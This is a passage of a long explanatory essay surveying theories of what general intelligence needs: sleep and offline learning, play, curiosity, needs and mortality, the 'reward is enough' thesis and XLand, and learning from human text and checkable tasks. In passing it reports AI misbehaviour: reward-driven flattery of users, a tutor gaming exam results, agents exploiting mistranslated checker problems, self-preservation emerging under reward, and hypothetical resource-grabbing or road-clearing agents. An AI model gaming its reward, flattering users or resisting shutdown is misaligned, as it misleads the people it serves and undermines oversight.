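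More selective versions might avoid this objection. In *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)*, Nere, Hashmi and colleagues (2013) simulated a sleeping brain that mainly weakens rarely active synapses that fit poorly with its other memories. *Molecular Mechanisms of Memory Consolidation That Operate During Sleep* describes another proposal, in which non-REM sleep weakens irrelevant memories and REM sleep then integrates the rest with older knowledge.

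Engineers can keep an artificial network's weights from growing too large without pausing its training. In a common method called weight decay, each training step also shrinks every weight by multiplying it by 1 − λ, where λ is a very small number.

Hoel's own theory is that dreams protect the brain from overfitting, which happens when a learner fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. An animal's days resemble one another, so its brain could overfit to them. Dreams are sparse and strange, and Hoel thinks their strangeness makes them useful. Engineers similarly corrupt a network's inputs during training, or use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units.

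People who play Tetris for hours tend to dream about it, though their dreams don't repeat actual games. In another study Hoel cites, people who practised a visual task too much got worse at it, and sleep restored their performance better than the same time spent awake. This fits his theory that dreams reduce overfitting, but it doesn't show that dreaming, rather than some other part of sleep, caused the improvement. A company training a model can also reduce overfitting by collecting more varied data, which a single animal can't do in its lifetime.

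A system that keeps learning after its release may need to do some work offline, though nothing here requires it to shut down every night. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a model that can keep only recent text in view. Before older text drops out, the model goes over it several times and stores the result in weights that change quickly. More passes, or longer "sleep", improved its multi-step reasoning about text it could no longer see. The tests used artificial tasks, mathematical problems and fairly small models. *Language Models Need Sleep* argues more broadly that lifelong learning requires alternating wake and sleep phases instead of separate training and testing.

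*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and Gonzalez, 2025) had models think about a text before anyone asked a question about it. On two sets of mathematical problems, this cut the computing needed at question time about fivefold for the same accuracy. Some of the saving comes from doing the work earlier, but the prepared work can also serve several questions, which cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5. The method worked best when the questions were easy to predict.

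These experiments are good evidence that offline processing is useful, but they don't show that a machine needs a drive to sleep. A timer can start the processing, and a second computer can do it while the first keeps answering queries.

### Reproduction, play and curiosity

*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that most animal drives solve problems that machines don't have. It starts from the fact that genes don't carry what a parent has learned, so a cat that hunts well still has clumsy kittens.

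A kitten plays to practise hunting while its mother still feeds it, because an adult that pounced so badly would starve. It needs the practice only because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten or write everything the adult knows into the kitten's genes. Gwern compares the kitten with a robot cat, or "catbot", whose maker can copy a trained network into every new body. The network then only has to adjust to small differences between bodies. He expects this to take seconds or minutes, while a kitten needs at least half a year to become competent. If the adjustment fails, the catbots can pool their raw experience and train on all of it.

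Evidence from robotics suggests that quick adjustment works. Engineers have trained networks to control robot hands and football-playing robots in simulations where the physics varied from one attempt to the next. The networks therefore had to learn to adapt within each attempt, and they then adapted to real robot bodies in the same way.

But the loss that reproduction brings may also be one of the pressures that made human ancestors good at learning. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares evolution with an outer loop that looks for the starting weights θ that minimise

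Σ_t L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ))

Here L_t is the error on task t, and the expression in brackets is the network after one step of learning on that task, with step size α. The outer loop therefore favours a network that learns a lot from one step, even if its error is high at the start. Griffiths points out that this tuning makes sense only if the learner gets limited data, because a learner with unlimited data could make up for a poor start.

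If parents could hand down finished skills, selection for the ability to learn would have been weaker. A catbot company can do without play, but it also loses this selection pressure, so its product could be an excellent cat that can't learn anything else. The pressure then has to come from the training environment. Varied simulations provide some of it because no single set of skills works in all of them, but the pressure covers only the range of variation that the designers include.

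Curiosity depends on how much time an animal has left to use what it finds. Suppose a forager knows a patch that yields 6 baskets of berries a day. An unexplored valley has a 10% chance of yielding 10 baskets a day and otherwise has none. If she spends a day exploring the valley, she gives up 6 baskets for an expected 1, an average loss of 5. If the valley is good, she gains 4 extra baskets on each later day, so the average gain from exploring is 0.4 baskets per later day. She should explore only if she expects to pick berries on at least 13 later days.

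This is why Griffiths expects people to explore less as they get older. Sharing information also changes how much exploration is worthwhile. If the valley has room for a hundred robots and they share a map, only one needs to be curious. It can explore for all of them, and their combined benefit makes up for the trip the next day.

Even the robot that goes doesn't need to feel anything like curiosity. Gwern says that programs do surprisingly well if they try a random action now and then. In a better method, posterior sampling, each robot picks one plausible theory of the world and acts as if it were true. Some robots succeed and others destroy themselves, and the network they share learns from both. Such stubbornness would be suicidal in an animal, but it can be a very efficient way for a population of robots to explore.

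Gwern thinks a learner acquires each of these abilities if and only if it helps the learner earn reward. He gives conditions for each.

| Ability | When it should emerge | When it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | The world holds surprises that the learner can remember, exploit and live long enough to benefit from | Existing data or simulations already solve the problem, or the world is too random for knowledge to help |
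| Memory | The world changes at a moderate pace | It changes so fast that memories go out of date, or so slowly that one fixed way of acting works |
| Learning new tasks quickly | The data include many rare situations | Rare situations are too few, or so many that they have too little in common |
| Self-preservation | Staying in the game brings rewards later in the same attempt | No later reward makes survival worthwhile |
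| Play | Each individual has to learn its skills afresh | Designers can copy the skills |

The conditions are specific enough to test, and the reasons for most of them are clear. His general evidence is weaker. He points out that GPT-4 did very well although nobody had built such drives into it. But the people who wrote its training text had been hungry and curious. Gwern partly accepts this, because he counts records of human behaviour, including years of video of foolish stunts, among the things that reduce how much an AI has to explore for itself. When nobody has yet explored a problem, those records don't help, and something has to do the exploring, even if it's only a program that generates and checks many attempts.

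### The limits behind the drives

Play, curiosity and perhaps sleep help animals cope with limits, so the limits may matter more than the drives. Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three such limits: people have little time to learn, only one brain to compute with, and no way to copy its contents to someone else.

A limited lifespan favours fast learning. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths estimates would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud.

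Limited computation makes it useful to break problems into parts. Computer analysis shows that nobody ever needs more than 20 moves to solve a Rubik's cube, but the shortest solutions follow little pattern and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a booklet and work through intermediate goals such as finishing one side. Griffiths describes the trade-off as choosing the computation c with the highest value of

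max_a E_c[u(a)] − cost(c)

The first term is the expected value of the action a that looks best after the computation, and the second is the penalty for computing. Without that penalty, an agent would have no reason to stop early or look for shortcuts.

Humans need teaching, writing and language because their communication is limited. A machine can also avoid this limit. Griffiths remarks that being destroyed may not be so bad for a system that can send its data to another copy of itself.

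He expects a machine without these limits to have a different kind of intelligence, and he expects human-like abilities in machines that face the same limits, such as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. A designer could therefore impose such limits in training by allowing only a few examples per task, penalizing computation, or restricting how much agents can communicate, none of which requires a machine that gets hungry or tired.

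Not every human limit is worth copying in a machine. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so it's easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement. He counts something as a requirement only if a system without it would be unable to learn in some significant range of domains. Learning from a few examples qualifies, because some new problems come with only a few, but shutting down every night doesn't seem to. Bakshi proposes 23 requirements and argues that making models bigger won't meet them all.

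### The case that minds require needs

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2018) argued in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* that computers, whatever their abilities, can't care. On her account, caring is based on needs, which people largely share, and a person adopts a goal only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so they have no real goals either. She concluded that people can't truly collaborate with AI systems, and that such systems are mostly unsuitable where a relationship between people is essential.

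Man and Damasio (2019) similarly observe, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in a changing world should have the overarching goal of preserving itself. Unlike Boden, they want to build machines with this goal, using soft materials and a process like homeostasis. They predict that such machines would have something equivalent to feelings and would work better across a range of environments.

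Enactive theorists, who see thinking as part of how a living body keeps itself going, have a stricter idea of what a need is. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks what would make a robot's interactions with the world meaningful to the robot. He starts with a system whose processes sustain one another, as the chemical reactions in a cell do. Such a system can adjust its behaviour to keep those processes going, which he calls sense-making. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without nourishment. A charging point means less to an ordinary robot because its parts stay intact when its battery runs flat.

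*Large Models of What?* (2024) applies this idea to language. It treats language as something that people with bodies and precarious lives do together, and concludes that language models can't be linguistic agents in the way humans are. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) goes further, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. It argues that choices matter to people because they know they will die, and that a machine can't care because it doesn't face death. It therefore calls artificial general intelligence a "category error".

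### Competence without needs

If general intelligence means an ability to learn and solve problems, a lack of care has to show up as something the machine can't do. Christov-Moore and colleagues give the most detailed account of how that might happen. A mortal agent can't prepare for every danger separately, so its best policy is to keep many options open. They measure this by empowerment, which in its usual form is

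max_p(a) I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions A can carry about the later state S′. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. In a terminal state every action leads to the same result, so empowerment is 0. To keep empowerment high for years in a changing world, an agent has to understand what causes what. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that understanding to transfer to new situations better than habits tied to one task.

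This is a proposal for experiments, and it overstates the role of mortality. A designer could reward empowerment directly. An agent that earns any kind of long-term reward would also benefit from keeping its options open, for the reason Gwern gives for self-preservation. A risk of permanent death can create this pressure, but the argument doesn't show that it's necessary.

Some evidence suggests that needs help a learner cope with change. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built an image classifier whose mistakes could damage its own ability to learn. It did slightly worse than a standard classifier in stable conditions but far better when the correct labels kept changing. They compared it with classifiers whose learning rates were fixed or changed randomly, but not with standard methods that adjust the rate automatically, so the benefit may have come from adjusting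 the learning rate rather than from the vulnerability.

Language models have already ruled out the strongest version of the claim. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that enactive theorists long thought the skill these models show with language was impossible without a living being's point of view. Those theorists now have to accept either that language models make sense of the world without living bodies, or that this skill doesn't require sense-making. The paper prefers the first option, because the second would weaken the enactive claim that human thinking depends on lived experience. Boden could accept the second without changing her view, because she said only that computers don't care.

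The weaker claim, that needs might help a machine that has to look after itself for years in unfamiliar places, is harder to dismiss. Models still make odd mistakes about everyday life, such as advising someone to walk to the car wash when they want to wash their car, and they are much worse at physical work than at writing. But a lack of experience with bodies and objects could also explain these failures, and engineers can provide that experience without making the machine mortal.

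### Caring without needs

Better performance wouldn't settle whether a machine cares, because critics could always answer that it performs well without caring. The answer largely depends on what "caring" means. In the comments on Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a reply to Boden's lecture, one reader argues that a robot vacuum cleaner looking for its charger is just like a hungry person. Another answers that a thermostat doesn't want a warm room, and that the vacuum cleaner is only a cleverer arrangement of switches. A third suggests that a system cares if it represents its goals, compares them with actual or imagined situations, and weighs them against each other. By that definition, a machine could care about something without being hungry.

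Boden would require goals that rest on needs, but what counts as a need is also unclear. She included the psychological needs described by Abraham Maslow, whose list contains belonging and esteem as well as food. If those count, the absence of hunger doesn't show that a machine has no needs, and she would have to explain why it couldn't need company or approval. Conscious Entities also objects that Boden seems to rest human motives largely on social life, yet a child who grew up alone would still have motives, and it's not obvious that computers can't be social.

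The enactive answer avoids this difficulty by making needs depend on how a system sustains itself. On this view, today's models clearly don't have needs, because a model's weights stay the same whether its answers are good or bad. People still disagree about whether caring requires this kind of self-maintenance, or whether living things just happen to be the only clear examples so far.

A machine that doesn't care may still cause harm. Harvey (2024) argues that AI tools have no motivations of their own, so any risk of robots taking over comes from their human users. Conscious Entities doubts that indifference offers much protection, and gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that avoids collisions by forcing everyone else off the road.

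Giving a machine something real to lose would also be harder than giving it a battery and a fragile body. If its owner saves its weights every night, the machine loses at most a day's learning in a fire and can start again in a new body. Under Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition, it is mortal only if nobody will restore it. To make it mortal, its makers would therefore have to give up the backups and copies that let a catbot do without play.

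## The view that one reward in a rich enough world is enough

A designer can give a machine a goal by choosing what its training rewards, without giving it a body that can die. In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", published in *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that a general intelligence may need no motive other than reward. They proposed that every ability we associate with intelligence can be understood as a way of getting more reward from the environment. If the environment is demanding enough, the choice of reward may hardly matter.

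### The squirrel and the pebbles

The best-known example of this view is a squirrel that only wants to minimise its hunger. Precup's McGill University lecture slides, *Reward is Enough*, reproduce the passage. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. Other squirrels steal, so it also has to bluff about its hiding places. All these abilities serve the one goal of minimising hunger, and the squirrel needs no separate goal for seeing well, remembering or deceiving. In the same way, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to understand some language, because what people say can help it predict the next mess.

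The reward can be even simpler than hunger. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes and criticises another example, in which an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. At first the agent only has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. Once it has cleared the nearest beach, it can get more by understanding tides, using vehicles or persuading people to help. Eventually it might found a company or invent new ways of making pebbles. There is no practical limit to the number of pebbles, so a cleverer agent can nearly always collect more.

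This view also explains why an ability exists. A program sorts photographs of crocodiles from photographs of logs because somebody asked for it, while an animal tells them apart to avoid being eaten, which also explains why it should worry more about mistaking a crocodile for a log than a log for a crocodile. A single goal also ties abilities together. Programmers used to treat the board game Go as separate problems of shape, local tactics and endgames. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, then trained simply to win, and came to handle all of these problems as parts of one game.

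### From explaining an ability to predicting it

The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a reward can express a goal.
2. In a rich world, it takes many abilities to get a lot of even a simple reward.
3. An agent that gets nearly as much reward as possible must therefore have those abilities.
4. A learner that trains on the reward will therefore acquire them.

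Steps 1 to 3 describe a successful agent. Step 4 predicts what training will produce, which doesn't follow from those steps. A pebble collector can gather pebbles steadily on the nearest beach, and every hour it spends looking for a quarry leaves less time for gathering them. If it never happens to find a quarry, training never rewards quarrying, however many pebbles a quarry would yield.

Sutton has acknowledged this gap. When the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked him in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) why the paper didn't discuss how an agent builds a model of the world, he answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Precup likewise leaves efficient learning as a challenge for researchers in her slides. Rajagopal (2023), in *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, lists some open questions, including which learning algorithm to use, what the reward should look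 like and how an agent could quickly apply its learning to new tasks. But the stronger claim keeps recurring. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) summarise the hypothesis as saying that intelligence "can emerge naturally from the maximisation of reward", which sounds a lot like step 4.

The squirrel example makes step 4 look easier than it is, because a young squirrel doesn't learn to store food from hunger alone. It inherits much of the behaviour, which natural selection took millions of years to produce. Precup's slides give the natural world as the one clear case of a rich enough environment, yet almost no hungry species in it has become generally intelligent. A defender can reasonably reply that squirrels have small brains and short lives, while a computer can have a bigger network and far more practice. But then the outcome depends on the learner as much as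 on the reward and the world.

### Whether the thesis is circular

Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. As he reads it, the paper defines intelligence as achieving goals, measures success by reward, and then concludes that maximising reward produces intelligence. He compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

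Sutton more or less accepts the definitional part. He told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the claim about environments has testable consequences. If two copies of a learner train in the same rich world, one to reduce hunger and the other to collect pebbles, they should end up with mostly the same abilities. Making the world richer should also broaden what they can do, even if the reward stays the same. Roitblat is right that the thesis is very hard to refute despite these consequences, because there is no agreed measure of richness and a defender can blame any failure on a world that was too poor. Precup's slides describe most of the environments in reinforcement-learning research as definitely not rich enough.

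Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse in a cave, for example, won't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, started with the rules, the possible moves and a method for searching through them. He doubts that it could learn even Monopoly.

The mouse is a poor example because it lacks wings. Selection can also produce new things by working on combinations of old ones. AlphaZero's designers supplied the moves but not the strategies, and Silver and Sutton point out that some of these strategies changed how people play. Roitblat's better point is that people had already turned each game into positions and moves before AlphaZero began learning. An agent in the open world would have to find useful ways to divide up its problems itself, and success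 at board games is little evidence that it could.

### One number for many goals

Vamplew and colleagues object to the idea that reward can be a single number, and they find no plausible candidate in the brain for one reward signal that covers everything. Animals have many needs to balance, and several signals track even the need for salt, including signals from taste and from sensors in the blood.

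A designer could combine several goals in a weighted sum, but this rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose a self-driving taxi can follow one of three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the reward is w times speed plus (1 − w) times safety, with w between 0 and 1, the balanced policy always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. Even if every passenger would prefer the balanced policy, no choice of w gives it the highest reward.

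Still, a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the taxi's reward were the lower of its two scores, the balanced policy would win. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. Four conditions from standard decision theory guarantee that some number u(h) represents the ranking:

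- The ranking covers every pair of options.
- It contains no cycles.
- If A is at least as good as B, mixing the same chance of C into both doesn't change that.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A designer can then pay the agent the change in u after every step. But that payment may depend on everything that has happened so far, which the agent or its designer would have to remember. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, under which the value of a history breaks down as

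u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is how much h counts. Given their interpretation of the terms, a goal can be expressed this way if and only if it meets all five conditions.

Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single number can't express every reasonable goal. One example is a rule that no saving in time, however large, can justify any extra risk to a passenger. Another is to drive as fast as possible while keeping the average accident rate below a limit. It's less clear that this limitation is an obstacle to general intelligence. A very large penalty for accidents comes close to an absolute rule, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could be enough for knowledge, learning and imitation.

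Sutton himself replies that people who want a big car and a nice house but can't afford both are choosing between strategies for getting one underlying reward, not between two separate goals. He calls the idea of a single reward number a null hypothesis, though, and admits that nobody knows what our rewards are.

The better argument for several rewards is that they help an agent adapt when priorities change. If a self-driving taxi receives only a total score and its owner suddenly cares more about safety, it has to learn again from the new totals. An agent that tracks speed and safety separately can prepare a policy for each possible balance and switch immediately. This flexibility is close to what people mean by general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that natural selection has a single objective, yet it produced animals with many internal rewards, so a learner with one reward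 could in principle develop its own. They think it is more practical for designers to supply these rewards, and supporters of built-in drives take that suggestion much further.

### Agents trained on generated games

The same year, DeepMind ran an experiment that comes close to testing step 4. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the landscape, objects and rules of each game. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each game has up to three players, and each player has a gadget that can freeze objects or temporarily remove objects and players. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of real time, and a player earns one point for each step in which its goal is met. The agent has a first-person view and is given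 its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own score.

After training on 700,000 games, the final agent could play games it had never seen, including hide and seek and capture the flag. It scored at least one point in every test game that a human could solve, which is a low bar, but it also averaged 585 points out of a possible 900 on a set of hand-designed tasks. In one task, the target was on a high floor with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving things around when stuck.

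The training process matters more here than the ramp, because ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of games did not work. The team added a filter that tried each new game ten times and rejected those the agent already played well, those it played no better than random, and those where random play did well. For the first two generations of agents, the team also replaced the usual reward with one for reaching a goal, undoing it and reaching it again. This got the agents to move objects around instead of standing still once they might be scoring. An agent trained with these methods earned some reward in 84% of games after 16 billion steps, while one trained without them learned nothing useful. Later in training, when agents had a skilled teacher to copy, removing the filter still cut scores on their weaker games by about 65%.

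This counts against step 4, at least for the methods of 2021. A reward and a varied world were not enough until people controlled the order of the games and temporarily changed the reward. XLand's agents also had a huge variety of goals, rather than the single reward of the pebble example, and were told which goal to pursue. Their breadth may therefore come more from the range of goals than from the richness of the world.

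*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, AdA, which trained in a larger version of XLand with some rules hidden. AdA could attempt a new task several times and remember what had happened, so it learned to experiment on early attempts and use the results on later ones. On many unfamiliar tasks, it improved about as quickly as people did. The paper credits a vast range of tasks, a large network with a long memory, and automatic selection of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. But AdA learned quickly within a task only after an enormous amount of slow training, and its world still consisted of simple objects and rules.

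### The cost of experience

Sixteen billion steps in XLand are about 68 years of continuous play. The computers ran them in under four days, at roughly 50,000 steps a second, but the objection is that there is no limit to how much experience an agent might need. Suppose an agent has four options at each step and earns a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row. By random trial, it would need about a trillion attempts on average. That would take 14 years at XLand's speed, or about 22 million years if the reward required 30 correct choices.

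Agents don't have to search at random, of course. Sutton's usual answer is that a learner can create its own guidance from a distant reward. A chess program gets no reward until the game ends, but it can learn a value V(s), its prediction of the final result from position s. After each move it compares its predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the new position, r is any immediate reward and γ discounts future rewards. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than expected, and the program can learn from it without waiting for checkmate. This makes learning far more efficient once some games have been won. It can't help an agent that has never reached a reward, because such an agent has nothing to predict.

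Earlier learning can help with that. The trained XLand agent could improve a great deal at a new game with 100 million further steps, while an agent starting from scratch often failed completely. The 100 million steps took about half an hour of computing but amounted to five months of play. The easiest source of earlier learning to use is what humans have already written down, and by 2025 Silver and Sutton no longer proposed doing without it.

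### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton explain that agents trained in simulators mastered closed problems with exact rewards but never learned to handle the open problems and unclear rewards of the real world. Language models gained breadth from human data but, Silver and Sutton think, lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They want to combine that breadth with the ability to discover. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and in 2024 reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

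Silver and Sutton also change where reward comes from. Companies often train a model on an expert's opinion of its answer, given before anyone has acted on the answer. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe after only reading it. Silver and Sutton would rather have somebody bake the cake and report how it tasted. They call this a grounded reward because it measures a consequence in the world. Relying on an expert's rating can hold an agent back, since the agent gets no extra credit when a recipe is better than the expert realises. Other grounded rewards include exam results, heart rate, the strength of a new material and carbon dioxide levels.

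The old thesis survives only as a possibility. Silver and Sutton still mention the argument that one signal could be enough for broad intelligence, but they grant that pursuing one signal doesn't seem to give people an AI they can steer. Their alternative is a neural network that turns many signals into a reward to suit the user:

r = f(x, u; φ)

Here x is the measurements, u is what the user has said and φ is the network's adjustable weights. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward r might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The agent learns to increase r, while the user's feedback gradually changes φ. The reward is still one number, but it depends on many signals, which partly provides what Vamplew and colleagues wanted.

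A reward based on measured consequences can still measure the wrong thing. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach its pupil to pass the exam and little else. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward, as they do with one another, though they say this isn't guaranteed. They give the same answer to the old worry that a machine with one simple goal would use up the Earth's resources in pursuing it, which Vamplew and colleagues raise about the pebble collector. But if users' satisfaction determines the reward, the agent also has a reason to please them, and today's models already flatter people for much the same reason.

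Agents gather experience more slowly in the real world than in simulation. XLand could fit decades of play into a few days because it was a simple simulation. A drug trial can't be sped up this way, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays could slow AI's improvement of itself. Their plan therefore depends on agents that need little new experience, or on simulations that are much richer than XLand and still fast. Google DeepMind has been working on the second. Its Genie 3 model (2025) generates explorable worlds from a written description, and its SIMA 2 agent can act in them. SIMA 2 runs on Gemini, the company's language model, so it already has a great deal of human knowledge before it learns anything in those worlds.

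Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue learning from experience at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at a reported figure of about one billion dollars, the largest ever for a European start-up.

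## The view that human text and checkable tasks are enough

Silver and Sutton's current plan begins with models that have already learned from human writing. Some researchers think this learning provides most of what a model needs for general intelligence. Hunger, rivals and long childhoods shaped people who could think about almost anything, and those people wrote down much of what they worked out. Someone who reads a good account of how to prepare nardoo doesn't have to repeat the generations of trial and error behind it. On this view, a model can get from text what evolution and culture took so long to produce. It then needs plenty of hard problems, and a program to mark its answers, to become good at using what it has learned.

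### What it takes to predict the next word

Predicting the next word can teach a model general abilities, even though the task sounds narrow. Knowing grammar and common phrases improves its predictions up to a point, but to improve further, it has to model what the text describes.

A textbook might ask what remainder 7^100 leaves when divided by 5 and print the answer, 1, right after the question. A model that has learned only that the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 4 might give each of those numbers a probability of 0.2, and its penalty would be −ln 0.2, or 1.61. To do better, it has to use the facts that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, that the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1 in a repeating cycle, and that 100 is a multiple of 4. If it then gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, its penalty falls to 0.01.

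A detective story works the same way. If there are four suspects and the last page begins "The murderer was", giving each suspect equal probability gives a loss of 1.39 nats. A model can lower that loss by tracking who had a key, who lied about the train, and what each suspect thought the others knew. Humphrey and Dunbar thought apes needed these skills to deal with one another, and here they reduce prediction error even though the model faces no real rival.

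A model can often use shortcuts, though. It might learn that the murderer is usually the least likely suspect, or it might have seen the exercise before. Bhatia's small model learned to solve scrambled 15-puzzles and still failed on a board one move from completion. More varied text makes shortcuts less reliable, but nothing guarantees that the model will learn to understand the subject instead.

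The incentive to reason is also weak. In the textbook example, reasoning lowers the loss by 1.6 on one token. Averaged over a 500-token page, that is about 0.003 per token, whereas spelling and grammar help predict nearly every word. This is one reason to expect a model to learn reasoning late and to need an enormous amount of text to do so.

A more common objection is that a system trained on human writing can't become more capable than the writers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A chemist can write that a powder turned blue after simply looking at it, but a model predicting the word "blue" has to work out the colour from the description of the experiment. The objective can therefore reward ability beyond the human level, though this doesn't show how far beyond it training will get.

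### Speakers without listeners

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI and the brain, pointed out in 2020 that evolution faced a chicken-and-egg problem that AI doesn't. Early humans had no reason to put complicated ideas into sounds unless somebody could understand them, and no reason to listen for such ideas unless somebody was expressing them.

A little arithmetic shows why this could slow evolution down. Say that an ability to use richer language costs a forager c, in energy and time spent learning, and brings a benefit b if everyone around her has it too. When only a fraction p of her group has it, her net gain is roughly

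pb − c

which is positive only if p is greater than c/b. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the ability doesn't pay until a fifth of the group already has it. Evolution may have got round this through small steps that were each useful on their own, or through families in which several members shared the same mutation, but either route could take a very long time.

A language model starts with p close to 1, because its training data come from millions of people who already used language to express ideas. Byrnes made the same argument about technology. Evolution couldn't select directly for skills that are useful in a technological society, because they bring no advantage before one exists. A model can learn these skills from manuals and code.

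Ngo had already concluded from OpenAI's GPT-3 that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Byrnes went further and argued that GPT-3's main problem was its architecture, since human language alone had given it a wide range of human-like concepts.

Recent mathematics has a good example of what a model can do with this inheritance. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He used it in a paper on curvature, and another mathematician extended that work. In October 2026, Sauer found the trick and both papers in an OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be further apart.

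Sauer also repeats the common remark that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. If so, finding new uses for old tricks is a large part of mathematicians' work, and a sceptic who objects that the model only recombined what people had invented could say the same of much of that work.

### Training on tasks that a program can mark

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its author did, even if the author never solved the problem. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards it for solving the problem. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem. How much training strengthens or weakens the steps in each attempt depends on its weight,

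A = r − r̄

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward for the group. If 2 of 16 attempts are right and each right answer earns 1 point, r̄ is 0.125. The two successes get a weight of 0.875 and the failures get −0.125.

If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining on human text therefore has to come first, to give the model its first successes. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. For a model with a one-in-a-million chance, the figure is about 0.002%.

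Training on many different problems favours habits that help with most of them, such as trying a simple case first, checking a result or giving up on a method that isn't working. It can also favour solutions that no person has found, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof.

But a model stops learning from problems it always solves, so companies need a steady supply of harder ones. A typical training environment has software for the model to use, a set of tasks, and a program that marks the result. For example, the software might imitate an online shop, the task might be to refund a particular order, and the program might then check the shop's database. In 2025, start-ups such as Mechanize began building such environments for AI companies, and another start-up, Prime Intellect, opened a public hub for sharing them.

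Some companies now use real work as training material. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees recently valued at $300 million, lets customers connect an open model to the software they use, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. Two of its customers use it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing businesses. Its founders compare today's models to very clever graduate students in their first job, and say the economy pays more for thirty years of experience.

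A program's grades are only as good as its instructions. *Left to Solve*, a website where people set AI agents to work on open mathematical problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some were valid proofs of problems that someone had mistranslated into the checker's language.

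### What models have done in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. It is far too long for a person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

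The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had already written in Lean's standard library. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false one.

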